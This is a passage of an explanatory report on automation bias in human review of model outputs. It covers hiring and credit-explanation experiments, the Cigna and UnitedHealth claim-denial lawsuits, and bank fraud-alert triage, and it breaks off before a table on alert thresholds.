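The idea that good AI makes people careless owes much to a field experiment on hiring. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* starts from a simple model in which a recruiter can either trust the AI or check the application properly. Checking takes effort but always gives the right answer. If a correct decision is worth 1 and the effort of checking subtracts 0.1, checking is worth 0.9. The recruiter should therefore check if the AI leaves them 80% sure about a candidate, because trusting it is worth only 0.8, but not if it leaves them 95% sure.

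In the model, an AI that always leaves the recruiter 80% sure leads to no mistakes, because the recruiter checks everything. A better AI that leaves the recruiter 95% sure leads to mistakes in 5% of cases, because the recruiter no longer checks. Accuracy is perfect when the AI is useless or flawless, and can be lower in between.

The recruiter's choice is still sensible, since the time saved is worth more than the lost accuracy. Whether the employer agrees depends on how much a mistake costs. At a bank, a wrong decision may cost far more than a reviewer's time, and the customer may bear much of that cost.

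To test the model, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 applications each for a software job, judging only the applicants' mathematical ability. The applications came from an OECD survey that had tested the applicants' maths, so the right answers were known. The recruiters earned their usual hourly rate plus up to $20 for accuracy. Some had no AI, while others had an AI that was right about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time or almost always. Those with an AI were told in their instructions how accurate it was.

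The first 12 applications were practice, with feedback, and the other 32 counted. The results below cover the 162 recruiters who passed an attention check. Each figure is the average for recruiters without the AI plus the AI's estimated effect.

| AI's own accuracy | Recruiters' accuracy | Score weighted by confidence (1 to 10) | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 72% | 7.1 | 20 |
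| 75% | 75% | 7.4 | 30 |
| 85% | 74% | 7.2 | 19 |
| Almost 100% | 85% | 7.8 | 19 |

The well-known finding that recruiters did worse with the better of the two imperfect AIs depends on a score that counted both whether their answers were right and how confident they were. The difference between the two groups on that score was of borderline statistical significance. Their share of right answers differed by only one percentage point, which could easily be due to chance.

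The difference in time is much clearer, but recruiters with the 85% AI were not measurably quicker than those with no AI. The weaker AI seems to have made recruiters work harder, while the stronger one left their effort about the same. Dell'Acqua changed the AI's accuracy and its description together, so recruiters may have been reacting to its mistakes or to the warning about them. If they were reacting to the warning, a bank could get the same effect by telling staff how often its model is wrong.

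The table also contains strong evidence of algorithm aversion. Recruiters with the 85% AI made about 26 mistakes per 100 applications, although the AI made only 15. At least 11 of the 26 must therefore have come from rejecting correct advice. Even recruiters with the almost perfect AI overruled it about 15% of the time. Those who said they had considerable hiring experience gained 11 points of accuracy from it, while the others gained 17. Middle managers tend to be experienced too, and may be just as reluctant to follow a model that is more accurate than they are.

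Dell'Acqua suggests that firms may sometimes do better with lower-quality AI. It would be strange for a bank to choose the weaker AI, though, because recruiters who used it were right 75% of the time, the same as that AI on its own. The stronger AI, at 85%, would have been more accurate than them without any help.

*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) summarises a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone. Adding people usually lowered accuracy when the AI was better than they were, but when the people were better, the two together did better than either alone. In the experiments from 2022 and 2023 only, the review found no overall effect in either direction.

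### When correcting the AI takes effort

Bengio and colleagues also cite an experiment with 2,784 participants as evidence that people correct fewer of an AI's errors when correcting them takes more work, or when they like AI. The original study supports both claims, but a bank manager might misinterpret the results.

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked American online workers to check figures for greenhouse gas emissions. Each participant saw ten tables from company reports, each with a value that had supposedly come from an AI. The researchers had chosen the values themselves to control the errors. All participants had to mark wrong values, and half also had to type in the right ones.

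The extra work of typing in the right value made participants correct fewer errors, but it also made them reject fewer values that were already right. Their accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% against 66% for the others, but did not differ once the researchers took participants' characteristics into account.

A week earlier, 1,230 of the participants had answered a survey about their attitudes to AI. The sceptics caught more errors than those who liked AI and, although they also rejected more correct values, were more accurate overall. The researchers could not assign attitudes at random, so something else about the sceptics may explain their results.

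The sceptics also benefited from how often the AI was wrong. The researchers scored the last seven tables, and the AI's value was wrong in four of them. The table shows how many mistakes two hypothetical reviewers would make in 700 cases: a sceptic who catches 75% of wrong values and rejects 30% of right ones, and a trusting reviewer who catches 60% and rejects 20%.

| Wrong values among 700 | Sceptic's mistakes | Trusting reviewer's mistakes |
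|---|---|---|
| 400, as in the experiment | 190 | 220 |
| 35, as with a model that is 95% accurate | 208 | 147 |

Reviewers who are sceptical of AI do better in the experiment but much worse at the bank, so this evidence does not support choosing reviewers for their dislike of AI. By the same arithmetic, modest paperwork for overrides looks less harmful, because it discourages bad overrides as well as good ones, and when a model is accurate there are many more chances to make a bad override than a good one. Beck and colleagues ask whether loan officers would behave the same way if rejecting an AI's recommendation required extra documentation.

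The researchers suggest that managers who want to remove the burden split the job, so that one person marks the output as wrong and another works out the correction. In a credit team, an officer could flag a doubtful refusal with one click and leave a colleague to collect the documents.

Participants' knowledge mattered far more than how much they had to type. They caught 82% of misspelt or invented numbers and about 77% of numbers taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of mistakes that required an understanding of the reporting rules to spot. Only 21% of participants accepted a value that was correct for a technical reason few of them knew.

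Two other changes had no clear effect. Participants who could win a 75 pence bonus for finishing in the most accurate tenth did no better than the rest, and it made no clear difference whether the first three values were all right or all wrong. The study had no group that worked without AI values, so it can't show how many of the mistakes came from deferring to the AI and how many from the difficulty of the tables.

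### An explanation can make a bad rule look sound

In February 2025, Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) published *Credit where credit is due*, an experiment on whether explanations help people spot mistakes in credit decisions (Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues, 2025). The participants were 8,860 British adults recruited online, who were consumers rather than bank staff. Each imagined being the applicant in five cases, decided whether to accept or challenge the algorithm's decision, and was paid for each right answer.

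Participants all saw the same applicants but got one of four explanations at random. The baseline listed all the data available to the algorithm, including data it had not used, with their sources and the average for past applicants. The second showed only the factors the algorithm had used and how much each counted. The third added sources and averages to those factors, and the fourth also gave the exact rule. The table shows the share of people who judged each case correctly with the baseline explanation, and the change in percentage points with each of the others.

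| Case | All available data | Factors used | Factors with sources and averages | The same plus the exact rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct approval | 96% | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| Correct refusal | 94% | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Refusal based on false data | 92% | +2 | +2 | 0 |
| Refusal based on one factor alone | 77% | −6 | −6 | −18 |
| Refusal that ignored relevant facts | 51% | −11 | −15 | −20 |
| All five cases | 82% | −3 | −4 | −7 |

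In the case with false data, the algorithm had counted a debt collection account that the applicant did not have. Almost everyone noticed, since they only had to compare two entries. In the next case, the debt account was real, but the algorithm looked at nothing else. It ignored that the applicant earned £180,000 a year and was using 11% of the available credit. Here people had to question the rule itself, and those who could read the exact rule were the least likely to do so.

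Belton and colleagues suggest that people who see a rule check whether the algorithm followed it and stop asking whether it is a good rule, though the experiment did not test this hypothesis directly. With the baseline explanation, 72% of people were confident that they could challenge a wrong decision. The other explanations, which showed how the algorithm worked, raised this by four to six points but made people worse at challenging wrong decisions. A bank that surveys its staff about a new explanation screen could easily mistake their higher confidence for better performance.

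These results seem to conflict with the microloan experiments, in which explanations helped evaluators who had plenty of information. Those evaluators may have benefited because they were used to judging borrowers and could compare the model's reasons with dozens of other facts. In the FCA experiment, the explanation that worked best kept the unused facts in view. That could matter in a case like that of the German couple with the severance payment, where an adviser who reads "no income, so refuse" can confirm that the income field is empty and conclude that the refusal is correct without considering the payment.

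The distinction between false data and a bad rule is particularly important for managers because a bad rule calls for a challenge to the model rather than a correction to one file. The more detailed explanations made bad rules harder for consumers to notice. A manager could ask for a screen that also lists relevant facts the model did not use, though somebody would need to test it on staff first.

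The experiment has limits besides its participants. All three wrong decisions were refusals, so it did not test whether people would catch bad approvals. The researchers labelled decisions as right or wrong using their own simplified prediction of missed payments, and a cautious lender might have defended one or two of the "wrong" refusals. Every group also received some explanation, so there was no comparison group without one.

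### Do professionals defer less?

People who know the work and care about the result seem less prone to automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) compared experiments that tested for this bias. Five that found it used online workers on tasks they had no stake in, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Three experiments with experts doing realistic work found much weaker signs of it, and four others with experts found none.

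This is encouraging for banks, but it rests on a handful of studies that differed in many ways. Lenders also have to predict the future, and according to the survey, most of the studies that found automation bias set people that kind of task, which is harder than classifying something in front of them.

A little training in AI may not reduce deference to it. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023) surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries about national security scenarios. Those with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to it, people with a little knowledge deferred to it more, and deference levelled off among the most knowledgeable. The survey compared different people, so it does not show that a short course would make anyone more deferential.

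In the experiment closest to banking, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues had 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring or lending decisions with advice from either a fair AI or a discriminatory one. The professionals were equally likely to follow either AI. The EU Policy Lab (2024), part of the European Commission, reported that they largely ignored the AI's advice. The EU Policy Lab (2025) reported that the fair AI reduced gender bias but did not eliminate it.

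So these professionals did not tell good advice from bad, but they were not especially deferential. Their failure is understandable, because discrimination is a pattern across many decisions, each of which can look reasonable by itself. A manager who can compare several hundred applications has a better chance of noticing discrimination, as with a badly calibrated score.

### Less time, more blame

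Researchers widely expect people to rely more on a tool when they are short of time. *Offloading Score* (2026) treats this as well enough established to test a new measure of reliance on AI. It gave 20 people one hour for a coding task and another 20 people four hours, on the assumption that a valid measure should be higher for the one-hour group.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment in pathology, found that time pressure did not make automation bias more frequent but did seem to make it more severe. The difference matters whenever a model recommends an amount. Suppose the right credit limit is €20,000 and the model suggests €40,000. An officer with enough time might settle on €25,000, and a rushed one on €35,000. The rushed officer's error is three times as large. A bank that only counts how often staff depart from the model would record both decisions as overrides and miss the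 errors.

The AI also improved performance in general, and time pressure did less visible damage when participants had the AI than when they worked alone. The researchers caution that how they simulated time pressure may explain why the frequency did not change. Together with the Chinese lender's weaker results in its busiest hours, the experiment gives managers a reason to protect reviewers' time, but it doesn't show how many minutes reviewers need.

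There is much less recent evidence on accountability. Bengio and colleagues mention it as one factor that affects automation bias. The bonus in Beck and colleagues' experiment is a poor substitute for accountability, because losing 75 pence is very different from having to explain a bad loan to a superior.

The effect of accountability probably depends on which decisions people have to explain. If a manager asks for reasons only when an officer overrides the model, agreeing with the model is the safe choice. If the manager instead asks about ten files picked at random each week, accepting a bad recommendation is also risky. A bank could test this by using the random checks in half its teams.

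### Remedies that have been disappointing so far

*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), a legal analysis of the EU law that mentions automation bias, describes the science on both the causes of this bias and its remedies as uncertain, though several remedies sound obvious.

One idea for reducing deference is to make people consider the opposite answer. Recchia and colleagues recruited 192 people online to answer difficult questions with help from a language model that was right 75% of the time. The participants knew that it was usually right. Half first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. This helped when the model was wrong but gave no advantage across all the questions. For a bank, the net effect would depend on how often its model is wrong and which mistakes cost the most.

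In a second study, participants researched the model's answers online, and one group also had structured guidance from the model. The guidance gave no overall advantage. After their research, both groups were more confident in the model's answers, including the wrong ones. A reviewer who spends longer on a file may therefore only become more confident in a mistake. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed an earlier experiment with more hopeful results and concluded that people had probably done well because they knew things the model did not, an advantage that shrinks as models improve.

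Another option is to have the AI withhold its prediction when its confidence is low. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested this in an experiment with clinicians. Withholding some predictions reduced the overall harm from automation bias, but clinicians missed more of the cases they should have caught. Perhaps some of them took a missing prediction to mean that nothing was wrong. A lender whose model gives no recommendation on doubtful applications should check whether its staff then approve more bad loans.

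*Unequal Uncertainty* (2025), an analysis rather than an experiment, argues that showing a model's prediction with a warning that it is uncertain can increase discrimination. A lender who sees the warning may refuse an applicant whom the model would have approved, and if lenders do this more often to one group, that group ends up worse off than with the model alone. The warning could also lead a lender to approve an applicant whom the model would have refused for lack of data. A manager would need to compare how often lenders overturn the model's approvals and its refusals in each group of customers.

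Researchers have also proposed delaying an AI's advice until people have made their own decision. This remains largely unproven in lending, because the main microloan experiment had no group that saw the advice without deciding first.

The evidence on planting known errors is also limited. In a study by Beck and colleagues, participants who saw three wrong values at the start caught no more errors afterwards than those who didn't. However, they apparently got no feedback on those values, so anyone who missed the errors learned nothing from them. This is a reason to tell reviewers promptly what they missed. Beck and colleagues suggest that future studies spread such cases throughout the task.

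### From an hour online to a year at a desk

Bank staff know more about loans than most of these participants and have their careers at stake, which should make them more careful. But they may check the same kind of output all year, and fatigue could make them less careful. The recruiters worked for only about an hour, the FCA's participants judged five cases, and Beck and colleagues acknowledge that ten tables may be too few to reveal the effects of fatigue.

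Errors were also far more common in the experiments than in practice. The imperfect AIs given to recruiters were wrong 15% or 25% of the time, and most of the five decisions in the FCA's experiment were mistakes. A reviewer whose model is wrong once in a hundred cases has much less reason to expect an error in the next file.

*Another potential AI problem* (Crosman, 2026), a June report for American Banker, described bank leaders' concern that bored staff will miss the mistakes of models that are usually right. Two weeks earlier, Insurance Journal's *Bank CEOs’ AI Obsession Collides With Warning From Watchdogs* (2026) reported that the European Banking Authority had been meeting national supervisors to ensure that human bankers adequately oversee the work AI increasingly does, including repetitive tasks. Both articles show concern, but neither measures how often staff miss errors.

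A manager could take that measurement by mixing old files with known outcomes into the normal queue and hiding the model's recommendation on a random half of them, which serves as the group without advice. If ten reviewers each handle 50 small loans a day and 2% of the files are planted, the team reviews 200 planted files in 20 working days.

That is enough for a rough estimate if the model was wrong on most of the planted files, but not for judging individuals, because each reviewer would see only 20 of the files. Someone who catches 40% of errors in the long run could easily catch four in one month and twelve in the next, so a manager who ranked staff by the results would mostly be rewarding luck.

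## Cigna and UnitedHealth: claims review under time limits and targets

Clinicians at two large American health insurers, Cigna and UnitedHealth, were formally allowed to override an automated system, but journalists and patients' lawyers say they rarely did. At Cigna, doctors reportedly had too little time to do so because they signed denials in large batches. At UnitedHealth, the reported obstacle was a target for keeping patients' rehabilitation stays close to the length a computer had forecast. Both companies dispute these accounts, and neither dispute has gone to trial.

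The clinicians were reviewers. Reports about UnitedHealth often call some of them "case managers", but they managed patients' cases, not other staff. The reports mention their superiors mainly as people who turned down requests for longer stays, so the evidence on middle managers is again indirect.

### Denials signed in batches

A claim for a medical test carries one code for the test and another for the patient's diagnosis. Cigna's PxDx ("procedure-to-diagnosis") system checks the two codes against a list of the procedures the company accepts for each diagnosis. If the test isn't listed for that diagnosis, the system marks the claim for denial and sends it to a medical director, a doctor the insurer employs to review claims.

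In a 2023 investigation with The Capitol Forum, the non-profit newsroom ProPublica reported that Cigna doctors signed denials in batches without opening patients' files. One former Cigna doctor said it took ten seconds to sign 50.

One of the claims was for a $350 blood test that confirmed Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, had a vitamin D deficiency. Cigna refused to pay, saying the test was not "medically necessary". When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency, although a deficiency is hard to document without a test. An outside reviewer then read his medical record and found the test justified, and Cigna paid.

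According to internal documents that ProPublica obtained, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours altogether. The table shows what slower reviews would have required, assuming a full-time doctor works 320 hours in two months.

| Average time per claim | Hours for 300,000 claims | Full-time doctors needed |
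|---|---|---|
| 1.2 seconds | 100 | 0.3 |
| 30 seconds | 2,500 | 8 |
| 5 minutes | 25,000 | 78 |

The 1.2-second average could include a few careful reviews, since a doctor who spent a minute on one file in every hundred and 0.6 seconds on each of the others would have the same average. But the doctor who signed van Terheyden's letter denied 121,000 claims in the first two months of 2022. Even if she had done nothing else during working hours, she would have had less than ten seconds per claim on average.

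In the pathology experiment, time pressure made people's errors larger, but they still looked at each case. A reviewer who signs everything on the list changes no decisions, so the error rate is the same after review as before.

### Why the doctors had so little time

Cigna's PxDx system saved money partly by making claims cheaper to deny. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team developed it, told ProPublica that paying small claims had been cheaper than reviewing them. An ordinary denial went through a nurse and a medical director and could cost a few hundred dollars to process.

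In 2014, Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list. It was then paying every claim for the test without review. Company officials estimated that listing it would add 17,800 denials a year and save about $2.4 million, or $135 per denial. They also expected it to "create a negative customer experience", but Cigna still added the test.

A full review at a few hundred dollars per claim would have wiped out the $135 saving, but a short one would not. If a doctor costs $150 an hour, a five-minute review costs $12.50. A manager who asked for five-minute reviews would still have been asking the company to pay for the doctors' time and, presumably, for some claims it would otherwise have denied.

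Medical directors received a monthly scorecard of how many PxDx cases they had cleared. ProPublica stressed in a later article that it had not reported that Cigna gave doctors incentives to deny care. Still, stopping to open a file did not raise a doctor's count on the scorecard.

Some executives did question the system. One who helped conceive it said they thought it might fall into a "legal gray zone" and asked the legal department, which approved it. But the question was whether the process was lawful, so the approval gives little indication of how many denials were wrong.

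Cigna called ProPublica's reporting "biased and incomplete". It said PxDx was created to speed up payment for certain routine screenings by automatically approving claims with the correct diagnosis codes. It also said it was "incorrect" to say its doctors rejected claims without examining them, and that the reviews do not deny anyone care because they take place after treatment. In its answer to a lawsuit, Cigna (2025) denies that PxDx is an "algorithm".

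The system may well have sped up payment for some screenings, but Cigna was already paying for the nerve test without review, so adding that test to the list could only produce more denials.

### Staying within 1% of the forecast

UnitedHealth's dispute concerns older patients who need nursing or rehabilitation after leaving hospital. They belong to Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of America's public insurance for older and disabled people. UnitedHealth manages this care through naviHealth, a company it bought in 2020. It renamed the company Home & Community Care in 2024, according to *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case* in Becker's Payer Issues.

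UnitedHealth's forecasting tool, nH Predict, estimates how long a patient will stay in a nursing facility and produces a discharge date. According to the patients' complaint, as summarised by The Hospitalist, it compares the patient's diagnosis, age and living situation with a database of six million patients.

Such a forecast can be accurate without showing how much care someone needs. Ziad Obermeyer, a physician who studies bias in algorithms, said in remarks reported by Futurism that some people leave nursing homes because they can't pay or have poor insurance. If patients with a broken hip tended to leave after 17 days because their coverage ran out, a tool trained on their records would forecast 17 days for the next patient, even if that patient needed 25.

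UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes a clear division of authority. About 2,000 care coordinators, who are nurses, physical therapists and other licensed professionals, can approve care, but only the roughly 122 medical directors, who are doctors, can deny it. Coordinators refer a case to a medical director if they can't tell whether a service is medically necessary. On paper, a coordinator who thinks a patient needs another week can approve it.

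The health news site STAT (2023) reported that naviHealth employees complained in 2021 that their superiors were rejecting their efforts to bypass the algorithm and pay for longer stays. Several of the patients were still so ill that they needed daily infusions for infections. *STAT's 'Denied by AI' series a model of solid investigative journalism* (Association of Health Care Journalists, 2024) adds that the company's doctors deferred to the algorithm even when staff argued for more time.

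The company also told case managers in 2022 to keep nursing-home stays within 3% of the length the algorithm projected, and tightened the target to 1% in 2023, according to a news report on STAT's findings reproduced by the AI Incident Database. Those who missed the target faced discipline or dismissal. One former case manager, Lynch, said the company fired her for missing it and for falling behind on paperwork, so her case does not show what would have happened if she had missed only the target.

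For a patient with a forecast of 16.6 days, 1% is about four hours. But STAT's summary of *Denied by AI* for the Online Journalism Awards describes the 1% as an overall target, which suggests an average over many patients. An average leaves more room in any one case, but other patients have to leave early to offset long overruns. If a coordinator has 30 patients with an average forecast of 17 days, their forecasts total 510 days and the target allows about five extra days among them. If one patient stays an extra week, the others must leave a combined two days early.

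Chance alone would make this target hard for one coordinator to meet. Suppose the forecasts are right on average and every coordinator makes sound decisions, but individual stays typically differ from the forecast by about six days. A coordinator's average for 30 patients would then typically be off by 1.1 days, while the target allows 0.17, so a coordinator would meet it about one time in eight. Over 10,000 patients, the differences would almost cancel out and the company would nearly always meet the target. Senior managers could reasonably use such a figure to check whether the forecasts are accurate overall, but a team manager who uses it to judge individuals will mostly be rewarding luck or early discharges.

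The Chinese lender's original targets encouraged officers to approve loans, whatever the model recommended. UnitedHealth's reported target was tied to the model's output, so each time someone departed from that output in a patient's favour, it counted against them.

### What UnitedHealth says the tool does not do

A naviHealth spokesman told KFF Health News that nH Predict is not used to make coverage decisions and that its predicted lengths of stay "are estimates only". The company says the tool helps families and facilities plan for discharge, for example by arranging care at home. In court, UnitedHealth Group says medical directors apply Medicare's criteria to each patient without relying on nH Predict.

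At least one record is hard to reconcile with that. STAT reporters Ross and Herman found that a naviHealth medical director had cited an estimate of 16.6 days when asserting that a patient named Walter no longer qualified for coverage. The payment denial came two days later. Walter's insurer was another company that had hired naviHealth, so this does not prove that doctors did the same with UnitedHealth's own members.

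UnitedHealth says coordinators use the forecast to help set the date for reviewing whether a patient still needs care, though they choose the final date themselves. At that review, the coordinator either approves a longer stay or refers the case to a doctor, who may deny the longer stay. If two patients have the same needs but forecasts of 14 and 21 days, the first may be reviewed a week earlier.

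So nH Predict may never have denied a claim and still have affected who received a denial. The target would have given coordinators a reason to refer doubtful cases instead of approving them.

The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) cites a Senate investigation that found UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-hospital care more than doubled after the insurer began using naviHealth and its tool, nH Predict, in 2019. Because UnitedHealth began using both at the same time, the increase could have come from naviHealth's stricter reviews in general rather than from the tool. The increase also began before the 3% and 1% targets that STAT documented, so it isn't evidence of their effect.

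### Where the lawsuits stand

Patients sued both companies in 2023. In each case they want the court to certify a class, which would let a few named patients sue on behalf of everyone in the same position.

| | Cigna (PxDx) | UnitedHealth (nH Predict) |
|---|---|---|
| Federal court | Eastern District of California | District of Minnesota |
| Main claims still alive | Breach of fiduciary duty, unfair competition | Breach of contract, breach of good faith |
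| Patients' deadline to seek a class | 29 October 2026, as proposed by both sides | 31 December 2026 |
| Trial | Set for 30 November 2027 | Ready about 6 December 2027 |

The dates come from a *Joint Stipulation* (2026) in the Cigna case and, for UnitedHealth, from Elkins's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026). Under the timetable proposed in August, the two sides in the Cigna case will not finish arguing about the class until March 2027. Another group of patients is suing Cigna in Connecticut over PxDx.

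The clearest factual finding so far favours Cigna. In its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California found that three of the six named patients, including the lead plaintiff, had never had their claims reviewed by PxDx. A Cigna doctor had sworn that every PxDx denial comes with a separate letter, and the patients offered no contrary evidence.

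The judge let other patients argue that Cigna had breached its duty to manage their plans properly. Mondaq's *Federal Court Refuses to Dismiss Challenge* explains that the plans required a "medical director" to decide what was medically necessary. A court generally assumes the allegations are true when deciding whether to dismiss a case, so the ruling does not establish how Cigna's doctors worked.

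A judge in the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota dismissed most of the legal claims against UnitedHealth because federal Medicare law overrides them. The remaining question was whether the company kept its written promise that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would decide insurance claims. In March 2026, the court ordered UnitedHealth to produce records dating back to November 2017 on the evaluation, pay and discipline of care coordinators and medical directors, as well as documents on its AI Review Board's oversight of the nH Predict tool. The court did not rule on whether staff had used the tool to decide coverage.

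Those records could show how supervisors applied the targets and whether any of them objected. So far, the public evidence comes mostly from former staff and leaked documents. The patients' lawyers have meanwhile turned to financial harm, arguing in the *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026), filed in August, that members overpaid for their insurance because they did not get the human review they were promised.

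### How much can appeals prove?

The most quoted figure about nH Predict is an "error rate" of 90%. Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, traces it to the patients' complaint. Potter, a former Cigna executive who now criticises the industry, explains that the 90% is the share of appealed denials that were reversed, and that according to the complaint only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Out of 10,000 denials, that would mean 20 appeals and 18 reversals, and nobody knows how many of the other 9,980 denials were wrong.

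Potter also reports that Medicare Advantage insurers together denied 3.2 million requests for advance approval of care in 2023, that patients appealed about 12% of the denials, and that more than 80% of those appeals succeeded. Roughly one denial in ten was reversed, but these figures also don't establish the overall error rate. The table shows two invented groups of 1,000 denials, assuming that appeals always reach the right answer.

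| Wrong denials | Share of wrong denials appealed | Share of correct denials appealed | Appeals | Reversed on appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 32% | 3.4% | 120 | 80% |
| 900 | 11% | 24% | 120 | 80% |

In the first group, patients mostly appeal when they have a strong case, so the reversal rate is higher than the insurer's true error rate. In the second, many of the people with the best cases are too ill or confused to appeal, so the reversal rate is lower than the true error rate. Both groups would look the same in published statistics.

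Appeals don't always reach the right answer either. A Cigna doctor upheld the denial of van Terheyden's claim before an outside reviewer reversed it. A successful appeal can also include medical records that the first reviewer never had, in which case the original denial may have been reasonable given the evidence available at the time.

An insurer can get a much better estimate of how many denials are wrong by having outside doctors review a random sample, including denials that nobody appealed, without seeing the original decision. With 400 files, a finding that 30% were wrong would be accurate to within about five percentage points. A claims manager could propose this without access to the model's code. Cigna had particular reason to try it, since it expected only 5% of patients to appeal a PxDx denial. Even if all those appeals had succeeded, about 285,000 of the 300,000 denials would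 have stood.

### Laws that require a clinician to decide

California passed the Physicians Make Decisions Act in 2024. The law, which took effect in January 2025, bars health insurers from letting software deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another qualified clinician may make that decision, after considering the patient's own history and circumstances. Insurers may still use AI in their reviews, but the tool may not base its determination solely on data about other patients. Arizona, Maryland, Nebraska and Texas passed related laws in 2025.

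An older section of the same California code, which patients cited in their suit against Cigna, already required a competent physician to make such denials, and the state's insurance regulations called for a "thorough, fair and objective investigation" of claims. Cigna put a doctor's name on every letter, so requiring only a clinician's decision might have changed very little. The duty to consider the individual patient is probably more useful. An inspector could check compliance with that duty using the kind of data Cigna already kept on seconds spent per case.

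State laws also fail to cover many patients. The Minnesota ruling shows how far federal law can override state rules for Medicare Advantage, the programme in which UnitedHealth used nH Predict. Federal law also largely exempts self-funded employer health plans from state insurance rules.

Little public evidence yet shows whether these laws have reduced wrongful denials. Random audits from before and after a law took effect would be more informative than the denial rate, which could also fall because insurers approved more claims of every kind, including ones they had good reason to refuse. But insurers would have to publish the audit results or give them to a regulator.

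### An error that saves money

A bank can turn down a good borrower without breaking any promise, and an insurer can reasonably charge any of several premiums for the same factory. But an insurer that wrongly denies a claim, whether for rehabilitation, a burst pipe or a stolen car, breaks a contract the customer has already paid for.

Claims reviewers can also learn more from wrong refusals than lenders can, because a denied claim leaves a medical file that another doctor can read. Timing matters more for some patients than for others. Van Terheyden was disputing the bill for a blood test he had already had, but a patient in rehabilitation may have to go home or start paying before an appeal is over.

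The biggest difference between banks and insurers is who pays for a wrong refusal. If a bank turns away 1,000 good borrowers who would each have earned it €500, it loses €500,000. If an insurer wrongly denies 1,000 claims of $200 and patients successfully appeal 5% of them, the insurer or the employer funding the plan pays $10,000 and keeps $190,000, less the cost of handling the appeals.

A lending manager can therefore argue for more careful review by showing that it brings in profitable customers. If a claims manager shows that doctors would overturn thousands of denials given five minutes for each, the same evidence shows that the change would cost the company money. The claims manager has to argue from the contract, the law or the risk of a lawsuit.

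## Bank fraud alerts: reviewing a queue of mostly false alarms

A bank's fraud model flags payments that might be fraudulent, and an analyst reviews each one. Most turn out to be genuine, so it is normal for analysts to overrule the model in nine cases out of ten, a rate that would indicate a serious problem in lending. Analysts therefore have real authority and use it constantly, but the bank usually loses money if they wrongly release a payment, while wrongly blocking one mostly harms the customer.

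Nearly all the evidence concerns analysts or whole banks. One American enforcement case is more informative about managers, because staff warned a superior about an alert system, to no effect.

### How a payment becomes an alert

When a customer sends €900 to a new payee at two in the morning, the bank's model scores the payment within seconds, using facts such as the amount, the device and the customer's past payments. The bank's thresholds determine what happens next. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar system at a large online shop, which scored card payments from 0 to 1,000. The shop automatically approved payments scoring below 500 (82.1% of transactions) and refused those above 617 (3.2%). Analysts reviewed the rest and could approve a payment, refuse it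 or escalate it to a senior analyst, who might contact the customer.

A person sees an automatic refusal only if the customer gets in touch. Some banks also block first and review later. Britain's Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between customers and financial firms, ruled in 2026 on the case of a man whose regular standing order to his own account elsewhere had set off an alert at Kroo Bank. Kroo restricted his whole account from 3.20 a.m. until 5.07 p.m., by which time he had confirmed that the payment was genuine. He then had to make eleven payments by hand.

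Reviewing money-laundering alerts is a different job from reviewing fraud alerts. The system looks for patterns, such as repeated cash deposits just under a reporting limit, and the money has often moved by the time an alert appears. According to *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026), the analyst has to decide quickly whether the activity has an innocent explanation, needs deeper investigation or should be reported to the authorities. The law generally forbids the bank from telling the customer about such a report, so a customer who could clear up a misunderstanding may never get the chance.

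A fraud desk manager is accountable for the backlog of alerts, fraud losses and complaints from customers whose payments the bank stopped. Reducing one often increases another.

### Why most alerts are false

Suppose a bank handles one million payments a week, of which 1,000 are fraudulent. Its model raises 10,000 alerts, including 700 for fraudulent payments. The other 9,300 are false alarms, so the model's precision, the share of its alerts that are right, is 7%. Reviewing them all at five minutes each takes about 833 hours. If each analyst reviews alerts for 30 hours a week, the bank needs 28 analysts.

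The model in this example is fairly good, but it produces far more false alarms than correct alerts. Although it flags 70% of frauds and only 1% of genuine payments, there are 999 genuine payments for every fraudulent one.

An analyst at this bank comes across a fraud about once every 70 minutes. An analyst who released every payment without looking would be right 93% of the time, but the bank would lose the money on all 700 frauds. A manager therefore can't judge analysts by their accuracy or their override rate.

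Published estimates of false alarms are mostly about money laundering. *Hybrid Quantum Algorithms for Trade Surveillance Analytics* (2026) cites industry figures that more than 95% of alerts are false. *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (2026) cites an estimate that false alarms take up about 27% of financial-crime teams' working hours. That estimate comes from Nasdaq Verafin, which sells anti-fraud software to banks. Both figures can be true if analysts close most false alarms quickly and spend the rest of their time on serious cases.

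A badly chosen rule can raise more alerts than any team could review. *Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money* (2026) works through a hypothetical case in which simple rules raise about 533,000 alerts a day and a machine-learning model raises about 255. At 20 minutes per alert, 12 to 14 analysts could handle the model's alerts. With the rules, analysts would have to choose more or less arbitrarily which alerts to read.

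### Moving the threshold

The table shows what might happen if the bank in the invented example changed the score at which its model raises an alert.

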